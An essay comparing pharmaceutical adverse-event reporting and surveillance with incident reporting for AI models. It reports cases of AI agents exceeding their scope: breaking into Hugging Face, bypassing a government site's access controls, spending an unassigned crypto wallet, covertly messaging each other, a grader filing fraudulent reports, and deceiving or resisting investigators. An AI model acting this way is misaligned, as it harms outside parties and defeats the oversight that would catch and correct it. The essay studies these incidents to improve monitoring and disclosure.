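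Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulated reruns of the cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 exceeded its scope. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it might act differently if it believed the consequences were real.

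## Reports of individual incidents

Some side effects are too rare to show up in a trial, and others appear only when people take a drug in ways its maker never tested. Regulators find many of these through spontaneous reports from patients, clinicians and companies. A single report can be the first sign of a new danger, but it doesn't show how common the danger is. In 2026, OpenAI began publishing similar reports about its models, after some of its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

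### From one patient to the FDA

Suppose a woman is hospitalized with severe liver damage three weeks after starting a new antibiotic. Federal rules don't require her doctor to report a suspected drug reaction, but the doctor can tell the FDA or the manufacturer. If the manufacturer learns of the case, it must report the case to the FDA.

Under FDA guidance and the international guideline ICH E2D, a valid report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. The reporter doesn't need proof that the drug caused the event. A patient is identifiable if the report gives enough detail, such as an age or a sex, to believe that a particular patient exists. A rumor that some people got sick doesn't qualify, because nobody could follow it up or tell whether two such rumors were about the same patient.

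The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (21 CFR 314.80) requires a drug company to report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, a lasting disability and a birth defect. An event can also count as serious if medical treatment was needed to prevent one of these outcomes. The company must then investigate and report any new information within 15 calendar days of receiving it.

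Other events go into periodic reports, which the company sends every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The company must also review information from any source, foreign or domestic, including scientific journals and unpublished papers. It must keep its records for 10 years, and the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval if the company fails to keep them or to report.

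The definition of an adverse event includes overdose, abuse, withdrawal and a drug's failure to work. An AI version of this definition would cover incidents from deliberate misuse of a model as well as from intended use.

### Why the label decides what is urgent

An event counts as "unexpected" if the current label doesn't list it, even if pharmacologists had predicted it, or if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. If the antibiotic's label mentions only hepatitis and the woman has hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, the company has to send the 15-day report.

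The label records the reactions the FDA already knows about. After the company adds hepatic necrosis to it, the company can leave similar cases for its next periodic report, which gives the agency's staff more time for reactions that aren't on the label. A company could try to exploit this by listing every reaction it can think of. The rule on severity and specificity makes that harder, since a vague entry doesn't cover a precise diagnosis. The FDA also discourages overlong lists.

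A system card could determine which incidents count as expected for an AI model, as a label does for a drug's side effects. If the card disclosed that an agent sometimes exceeds its instructions to finish a task, editing a file it was told to leave alone would be expected, but breaking into another company's servers would be unexpected because it is much more severe. The main AI reporting laws instead rely on fixed lists of harms. A developer may publish no card for a model it uses only internally. Every serious incident with that model would then count as unexpected, which seems right because outsiders know the least about it.

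### Reporting without admitting fault

A company can file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm. Under paragraph (l) of the same regulation, a report doesn't necessarily reflect such a conclusion by the company or the FDA, and the company may deny it.

Without this rule, a careful lawyer would want proof of causation before letting the company file anything, and 15 days is rarely long enough to get it. The rule doesn't keep the report out of court, where it might still help show when the company learned of a problem. AI developers also face lawsuits, and they have at least as much reason to worry because their logs often record exactly what a model did. A reporting law without a similar clause would tempt them to investigate slowly.

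As an exception, a company has to send a 15-day report on an event in a study it runs after approval only if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. This makes sense because a study has a comparison group and will produce better evidence than a single case.

### The database and what changed in 2026

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which had collected adverse event reports for drugs. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which covered products from vaccines to tobacco, and it planned to have them all in AEMS by the end of May. The public can now see reports as they come in instead of once a quarter. The launch did not change what companies have to submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026),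 a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

Publishing reports faster means people will see more suspicions before anyone has checked them, but it also lets outside researchers look for patterns sooner.

To find patterns in the reports, the FDA codes each event with a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. Doctors may describe the same condition in a dozen ways, and a computer can count the cases only if they have the same code. There are too many reports to count by hand. FAERS received more than two million in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

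### Finding a signal among millions of reports

A signal is a pattern in the reports that suggests a drug may be causing a particular reaction. One common way to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention the reaction with the share for all other drugs. The table below uses invented numbers for the antibiotic.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | Total |
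|---|---|---|---|
| The new antibiotic | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 398,000 | 400,000 |

The formula is:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Liver failure accounts for 30 of the antibiotic's 1,000 reports (3%) and 2,000 of the 400,000 reports for other drugs (0.5%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is therefore 6. If the antibiotic had the same share of liver failure reports as other drugs, it would have about 5.

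Under a widely used rule of thumb that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, a drug-reaction pair is a signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 120. The antibiotic easily passes all three tests, so someone should read the 30 reports.

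It would be a mistake to conclude that the antibiotic makes liver failure six times as likely. The PRR's denominators count reports, and nothing in the table shows how many people took the drug. If 10,000 people took it, the 30 cases amount to 1 in about 333. If 10 million did, they amount to 1 in about 333,000. The PRR is 6 in both cases. (Turning such counts into rates requires data on exposure, which comes from other kinds of monitoring.)

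The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. Suppose a television program about the antibiotic and nausea prompts 2,000 more people to report feeling sick. The 30 liver cases are now 1% of the drug's 3,000 reports, so the PRR drops to 2. If the program had instead been about liver failure and prompted 60 extra reports of it, the PRR would have risen to about 17.

General under-reporting does not distort the PRR. If doctors report only 1 in 20 of each kind of reaction to the antibiotic, a and b shrink by the same proportion and the ratio stays at 6. The ratio becomes misleading when people report some reactions to a drug more readily than others.

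### Judging whether the drug caused one case

A reviewer of the woman's report has to judge whether the antibiotic caused her liver damage. Many reviewers use the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. It assigns points to the answers to ten questions, with 0 for an unknown answer.

| Question | Yes | No | The woman's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 (no) |
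| Did the event begin after she took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 (yes) |
| Did she improve after stopping it? | +1 | 0 | +1 (yes) |
| Did the event return when she took it again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused the event? | −1 | +2 | +2 (no) |
| Did it return when she took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in her body? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not tested) |
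| Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unknown) |
| Had she reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 (blood test) |

Her total is 6, so the antibiotic is a probable cause. A score of 9 or more is definite, 5 to 8 is probable, 1 to 4 is possible, and 0 or less is doubtful. If her doctor later finds that she has viral hepatitis, the score for the question about other causes changes from +2 to −1, and her total drops to 3, which makes the antibiotic a possible cause.

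Software also has trouble judging whether something other than the drug could have caused an event. Lopez and colleagues built a tool in which AI agents assess the evidence and a junior human assessor assigns the scores, then compared it with a consensus of human experts on 1,562 pairs of drug and event. The tool and the experts reached the same final category 79.4% of the time. They agreed 85.4% of the time on the question about other causes, but most of that could have come from chance because one answer was so common. Agreement on that question was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

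A "definite" rating is hard to reach without giving the patient the drug again, and no responsible doctor would do that to someone with liver failure. AI investigators, by contrast, can rerun the situation in a simulation, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. They can also usually tell from the logs that the model did it. Finding out why is harder, and a model that recognizes the rerun as a test may not repeat what it did the first time.

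### How many reactions go unreported

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the reactions that occurred with those reported. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

Scaling up the number of reports does not give a reliable estimate of the number of cases. If doctors report 6% of cases, the antibiotic's 30 reports represent about 500 cases. But the middle half of the studies found reporting rates from 2% to 18%, so the true number could easily be anywhere from about 170 to 1,500, and a quarter of the studies found even lower rates. The reporting rate for a single drug also changes over time, for instance after a news story.

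A legal duty to report doesn't necessarily fix underreporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and notes that people can report accurately only if they are equipped to notice the event. This matters for AI because a user may never find out that an agent lied about its work.

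### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that began during the company's training runs in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents stuck on difficult tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

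Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. The announcement came quickly after the alarm, but in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't grasp the significance of this activity, and the tests resumed.

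A drug company's reporting deadline runs from the day the company receives the information, even if its leaders don't know about it, and the company must have written procedures for handling such information. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's deadline might have started running in May. But it might not have, because no one outside the company had yet been harmed and the drug rule defines "serious" by outcome. A rule for AI agents would probably have to cover near misses.

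OpenAI could investigate the causes in more detail than any doctor could, because it had the agents' written reasoning. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, which suggests that impossible tasks were an important risk factor. Most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, published a separate investigation.

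In early September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI acknowledged the episode and its own failure to disclose it. OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

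OpenAI responded that the AI world lacked standards for reporting such events. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents of misalignment as well as the misalignment properties of its models. Misalignment here means that a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. Drug labels similarly list the side-effect rates found in trials separately from the cases reported afterwards.

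OpenAI published the promised standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16. It commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior, and covers which examples OpenAI will report, how disclosure works and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally.

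OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, whereas a drug company that ignores the reporting rules can lose the right to sell its drug. OpenAI wrote the framework, decides which events qualify, and can change it. The reports still have some value, because they are often unflattering and OpenAI could have kept quiet about many of them.

OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest dated from January, and most were from May or June. In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. Its reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model under test paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, after reasoning that the money was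 effectively abandoned.

The delays varied widely. The four cases that OpenAI added that week all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. It apparently knew about the fourth earlier, and if so, it took at least ten weeks to publish that case after discovering it. But the newest of the 19 cases happened on October 6 and was public within ten days. A 15-day rule would not have affected that case, and it couldn't have sped up the discovery of the others.

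OpenAI uses AI models to grade the work of other models, and two of the cases also show that these graders can be unreliable. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the offending answers correct. In the October 6 case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Drug reporting doesn't share the weakness of having one company make both the product and its evaluator, although doctors who report side effects may be busy or mistaken.

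### Collections of AI incidents

METR keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions. The list had 44 cases in June 2026. METR grades each case on two four-tier scales. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and the deception scale measures what it did to avoid discovery. An agent at the lowest tier stays within the bounds of its task, one at a higher tier gets past routine security or monitoring, and one at the highest tier resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

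METR's tiers differ from the FDA's definition of seriousness, which depends on what happened to the patient. An agent that hid its actions from investigators would rank high on METR's scale even if it did no damage. That is reasonable for studying propensities, since luck may determine whether a deceptive agent causes harm on a particular day, but it is less useful for measuring how much harm agents have done.

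Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR warns that companies may have missed much worse incidents or kept them to themselves.

The list is also far from a random sample. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked out the most interesting attempts. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the last 2 anonymously. Anthropic's documents supplied seven times as many cases as OpenAI's because Anthropic had described more incidents in enough detail, so the counts don't show how often each company's models misbehave. The scoring is also odd because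 Claude Opus 4.7 placed each incident within its tier, including seven from its own system card.

For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 transcripts of ordinary use that people had shared online and found 698 credible cases of scheming or related behavior. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but it isn't the rate at which models scheme. People share conversations because something remarkable happened in them, which inflates the figure, but the figure also leaves out misbehavior that users never noticed. Like spontaneous reports on drugs, the 698 cases are more useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

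Researchers could in principle calculate a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for AI models. If 20% of the reports about one model involved deception and the figure for all other models was 5%, the ratio would be 4. Publishing ten times as many reports of every kind wouldn't make a developer look worse, but publishing only its most dramatic cases would, and companies currently choose what to publish. The method also needs thousands of reports and a shared set of codes like MedDRA's, so that "lied about the test results" and "falsified its output" count as the same event.

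The reports would need more detail, too. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing AI incident databases can't establish causes because they are voluntary and rely on public information, which usually leaves out an agent's written reasoning. They group the possible causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** are choices the developer made, for example in training data or standing instructions.
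- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent understands, decides or acts, such as misreading a request.

To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. The FDA's form collects similar information about a patient, including the dose and dates, other medicines, test results, the drug's lot number, and whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they took it again. The AI equivalent of the lot number would be the exact version of the model, which a user often doesn't know.

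### Legal deadlines for AI developers

Some AI incidents fall under reporting laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table compares these rules with the drug rule.

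| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rule | A serious event that the label doesn't list | 15 days from receiving the information | FDA |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| | A death | 10 days | Same |
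| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

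(The EU act has a separate rule for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. Their providers report to national authorities, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days.)

New York has the shorter deadline of the two states, but the triggers matter more than the deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model, and they count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic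 risk. New York's definition is largely the same.

Most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed do not seem to meet this standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events, and called for expanding them. He is probably right about the wiki and the cryptocurrency payment. The Hugging Face breach is less clear, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and lawyers could argue over whether they used deception and how much catastrophic risk they revealed.

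The EU code covers more, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and it would plausibly have covered the Hugging Face breach. But The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' posts isn't clearly either a security breach or serious harm. Drug law has fewer such gaps because even one patient hospitalized with a problem that isn't on the label is enough to require a report, so nobody has to predict what a new harm will look like.

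The public sees much less of AI incident reports than of drug side-effect reports. California exempts the AI reports from its public records law, and starting in 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without names. The FDA posts drug reports as they arrive, with the patients' identities removed.

### What California's advisers took from medicine

California's governor requested the report by Bommasani and colleagues in 2024, after vetoing a stricter AI bill. It recommends a government-run system for reporting AI incidents, and cites the systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft and cyberattacks as models. Developers would have to report incidents and users could choose to, roughly as drug companies must report while patients and doctors may. SB 53, which followed the report by a few months, also requires developers to report and lets members of the public do so.

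The advisers also want reports to go to whichever agency has expertise in the harm, since existing law may be enough to deal with many such harms. They cite aviation's confidential reporting system as a way to encourage honesty, because it lets pilots and others describe safety problems to NASA instead of to their regulator. They say incident reports complement trials and large studies but can't replace them.

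They recommend starting with a narrow set of harms to report and widening it later, because overly broad criteria have filled other systems with unhelpful reports. This conflicts somewhat with the first benefit they list, which is that a reporting system can reveal harms nobody thought to specify. The drug system avoids the conflict by accepting almost any report, then using its seriousness and the drug's label to decide whether someone should read it within 15 days. That takes a lot of staff and computing, but a narrow list written in advance would probably not have included thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki.

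They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from some mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary of the results. Drug companies get no such exemption and must report side effects that appear after a drug's release, however thorough their trials were. The case for an exemption looks even weaker for AI models, which often detect that they are being tested.

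## Monitoring of products in use

When a drug goes on sale, its label lists mostly the side effects found in its trials. Case reports then point to other possible side effects, but they don't include a count of the people who took the drug. To get that count, regulators search the medical records of millions of patients, which is called active surveillance, and they can order new studies when the records aren't good enough. AI developers have an advantage because they can log what their models do in ordinary use. But they can study only some of those logs, and many copies of their models run where the developers can't observe them.

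### Why trials miss harms

Most trials that support FDA approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 1,000 patients had could still affect as many as 1 in 333. A six-month trial also can't detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

Companies also choose whom to enroll in their trials, and they often leave out the patients most likely to have problems. Doctors prescribed the stop-smoking drug Chantix to people with psychiatric disorders, although the trials done before it went on sale had typically excluded them, according to the FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011).

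Downing, Shah and colleagues counted how often new risks emerge after drug approval in a 2017 JAMA paper (abstract in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). They followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one later safety event, meaning a withdrawal from the market, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings but only 3 withdrawals. For the drugs affected, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

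The rate of safety events was nearly four times as high for psychiatric drugs as for other drugs. It was almost twice as high for drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline as for the rest. This might be because hurried reviews miss safety problems, though the study can't prove it.

The study counted regulatory actions, so it missed undiscovered harms and included warnings that the FDA later withdrew. The share also depends on which actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%, but most of those actions were new entries under warnings and precautions, which Downing's team did not count.

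### Sentinel and the studies the FDA can order

A 2007 law required the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which became Sentinel. It relies mainly on insurance claims, which show when a pharmacy dispensed a drug and when the patient later went to a hospital. As of October 2025, it was still collecting data on 138.7 million people and held 1.5 billion person-years of records, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

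To study a suspected reaction, analysts pick out everyone who started the drug, add up how long they took it, and count how many were later diagnosed with the problem. They do the same for people who started a different drug, preferably one for the same condition. This gives them a measure of exposure, which case reports lack, and a comparison group.

The comparison is weaker than in a trial because doctors don't prescribe at random. If they give the new drug to sicker patients, it will look more dangerous than it is. Analysts can correct for differences that appear in the records, such as age and earlier diagnoses, but an insurance claim for a doctor's visit won't show that the patient had just lost his job.

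Sentinel can confirm a suspicion or weaken it. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), one published case of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant taking a beta-blocker led to a study of such drugs in children by the FDA, which then approved new label text on the risk. In another case, the FDA began investigating reports in July 2023 of suicidal thoughts and behavior among users of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm*. A Sentinel study of 2.2 million people starting a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug found no increase in self-harm with the GLP-1 drugs. The FDA's analysis of 91 trials also found no more suicidal thoughts or behavior than with a placebo, and these results led to the removal of a label warning,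 The Medical Letter reports.

The FDA can also use Sentinel to check a rate already on a label. It had allowed alosetron, a bowel drug, only under a special safety program. The rate of one serious complication in Sentinel's records was consistent with the rate on the drug's label, which helped the FDA decide to end the program.

When existing records aren't enough to answer a question, the FDA can order the company to study the drug further. It can require an observational study only if it finds that case reports and Sentinel's routine analyses won't be enough, and a clinical trial only if it finds that an observational study won't be enough either.

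The FDA often goes beyond the first of these steps. A Sentinel System (2024) presentation cites a review in which the agency had judged Sentinel's routine analyses insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, often because the data lacked clinical detail. Such data can miss changes in behavior, for example, because insurers receive a bill when a patient enters a psychiatric hospital but not when he becomes hostile toward his family.

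### The case of Chantix

The FDA approved Pfizer's stop-smoking drug Chantix (varenicline) in May 2006. By November 2007, reports had linked it to 116 cases of suicidal thoughts and 37 of suicidal behavior, including 19 deaths, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Psychiatric, Suicide Risks Lead to Warning on Smoking-Cessation Drugs* (2009). Zyban (bupropion), an older stop-smoking drug, had 46 cases of suicidal thoughts and 29 of suicidal behavior, with 10 deaths, over about a decade. FDA reviewers found no clear link between nicotine patches and suicidal thoughts or behavior.

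These numbers were alarming but hard to interpret. Quitting smoking can itself make people depressed, anxious and agitated, and since neither drug contains nicotine, people taking them may still go through withdrawal. About half of the Chantix patients in the reports had a known psychiatric history. Doctors may also have been quicker to report problems with a new drug than with one they had prescribed for years.

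In July 2009, the FDA required boxed warnings about these risks on both drugs. It also ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial, which did not produce results until 2016.

Meanwhile, the FDA sponsored two studies of patient records. The first matched 14,131 veterans who had started Chantix with an equal number of similar veterans who had started nicotine replacement, such as patches. Within 30 days, 16 of the Chantix users (0.11%) and 21 of the nicotine replacement users (0.15%) were hospitalized for a psychiatric condition. With so few cases, the data were compatible with anything from a 60% lower risk with Chantix to a 46% higher one. The second study, of 11,978 matched pairs in the military health system, found 18 hospitalizations with Chantix and 16 with nicotine patches.

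Unlike the case reports, these studies showed how many patients had taken the drug, but they could count only hospital stays, so both would have missed a patient who thought about suicide and told nobody. The FDA kept the boxed warning. Pfizer asked the agency to remove it in 2014, citing pooled results from earlier trials and observational studies, but the FDA's advisers voted to wait for the new trial, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*.

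The trial, called EAGLES, treated 8,058 smokers in 16 countries. Investigators randomly assigned them to Chantix, Zyban, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. About half had a stable psychiatric disorder, so this time the trial included the people doctors were most worried about.

*Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the investigators took their list of symptoms from the case reports. The list had 16 categories, from agitation to suicide. Anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal" counted only if they were severe, because they are common in nicotine withdrawal. Trained interviewers asked about symptoms at every clinic visit, so the count didn't depend on patients volunteering them.

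The FDA (2016) published these rates of clinically significant psychiatric events:

| | Chantix | Zyban | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric disorder | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

Patients' psychiatric history affected the rate of psychiatric events far more than the drug did. Among smokers with no psychiatric disorder, Chantix had the lowest rate of the four treatments, and the placebo group had a rate of 4.1%. At that rate, if a million such people tried to quit without any drug, about 41,000 could be expected to have a psychiatric event over a similar period. If they had all been taking Chantix, a few hundred case reports would not have been surprising, even if the drug were harmless.

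The result for smokers with a psychiatric disorder is less clear. The rate with Chantix was 2.7 percentage points higher than with the placebo, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 5.4 points, which makes it borderline statistically significant. By the trial's main measure, which counted events differently, the difference was 1.6 points.

Beard and colleagues, who included Pfizer employees, compared whether the data on that measure fit better with no increase in risk or with an increase of roughly the size the trial was designed to detect. For smokers without a disorder, no increase fit about 12 times as well. It fit only about twice as well for smokers with a disorder, which the researchers consider inconclusive.

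The result also depends on which events a study counts. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, counted psychiatric events of any severity and concluded that bupropion, the drug in Zyban, makes them more common. More than 95% of its data on these events came from the EAGLES trial, which had found no significant increase in moderate and severe events.

In September 2016, 10 of 19 FDA advisers voted to remove the boxed warning from Chantix, and the agency removed it that December. It kept a warning about mood and behavior in the main text of the label and added the trial results. Among smokers in the trial without a psychiatric disorder, 25% of those on Chantix stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 11% on placebo. A boxed warning that frightened smokers away from the drug would therefore have meant that fewer of them quit.

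The three kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The case reports showed that some people became suicidal while taking Chantix, but not how many would have become suicidal anyway. EAGLES measured that with a placebo group. The hospital records made a large increase in the most serious events less likely, but couldn't show whether milder ones increased. EAGLES had only about 2,000 people per group and excluded anyone the investigators thought was at high risk of suicide. It therefore can't rule out a rare reaction, so some of the early reports may have been of real side effects.

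The FDA was probably still right to warn people in 2009, given what it knew. It also ordered the study that could prove the warning wrong, which is the part most worth copying for AI. A shared transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone's delusion has the same weakness as the early Chantix reports, because it doesn't show whether the previous model was any better.

### What developers can and can't see

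A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log every prompt, reply and use of a software tool, along with the model's written reasoning, whereas no drug company has a record of every dose and symptom. The developer also doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a problem and report it.

Monitoring models in real use mostly avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

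However, the logs usually end when the user closes the window, so a developer can read dangerous medical advice its chatbot gave but may never learn whether the user followed it. Insurance claims have the opposite weakness, because they record the hospital stay but little of what led up to it.

Privacy restrictions exclude many logs from monitoring. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, corporate ChatGPT accounts, and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. An agent that handles a bank's accounts through the API could misbehave every day without affecting the published rates.

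Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, get no logs from copies that run on other people's computers. Copies of drugs are easier to monitor, because pharmacies bill insurers for generics as well as brand-name drugs, and those claims can be included in Sentinel.

### Misbehavior rates in ChatGPT

OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave, which also required it to measure what happened after release. Its researchers sampled about 1.3 million real conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Another GPT-5 model graded the last reply in each conversation against definitions of 20 kinds of misbehavior.

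This table shows five of them, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as true something its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
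| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results is impressive. OpenAI's simulation predicted that the rate would triple, and it did. But the simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose instead. It also failed to predict that replies encouraging emotional dependence would become about 2.5 times as common. Of the behaviors in the table, this is perhaps the one that most resembles a psychiatric side effect.

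These rates are per reply, whereas drug labels give rates per patient. At 322 per 100,000 replies, fabricated facts would fall into the European band "uncommon". But someone who gets 1,000 replies a year would receive about three containing fabricated facts on average, so the share of users affected might well be high enough for "very common".

Averages over all replies also obscure the risk to the most vulnerable people. Most ChatGPT users aren't delusional, and a request for a recipe gives the model no chance to reinforce a delusion. The rate is 5.2 per 100,000 overall but could therefore be far higher among users who have delusions. EAGLES addressed this problem by reporting results separately for people with and without psychiatric disorders. A developer could similarly report how often the model reinforces a delusion when a user expresses one, but it would have to infer a sensitive fact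 about the user from the conversation.

#### Errors in the measurements

An automated grader makes two kinds of mistakes, and for rare behaviors the false alarms can swamp the real cases. The rate that it reports is:

reported rate = (true rate × share of bad replies caught) + (rate of good replies × share wrongly flagged)

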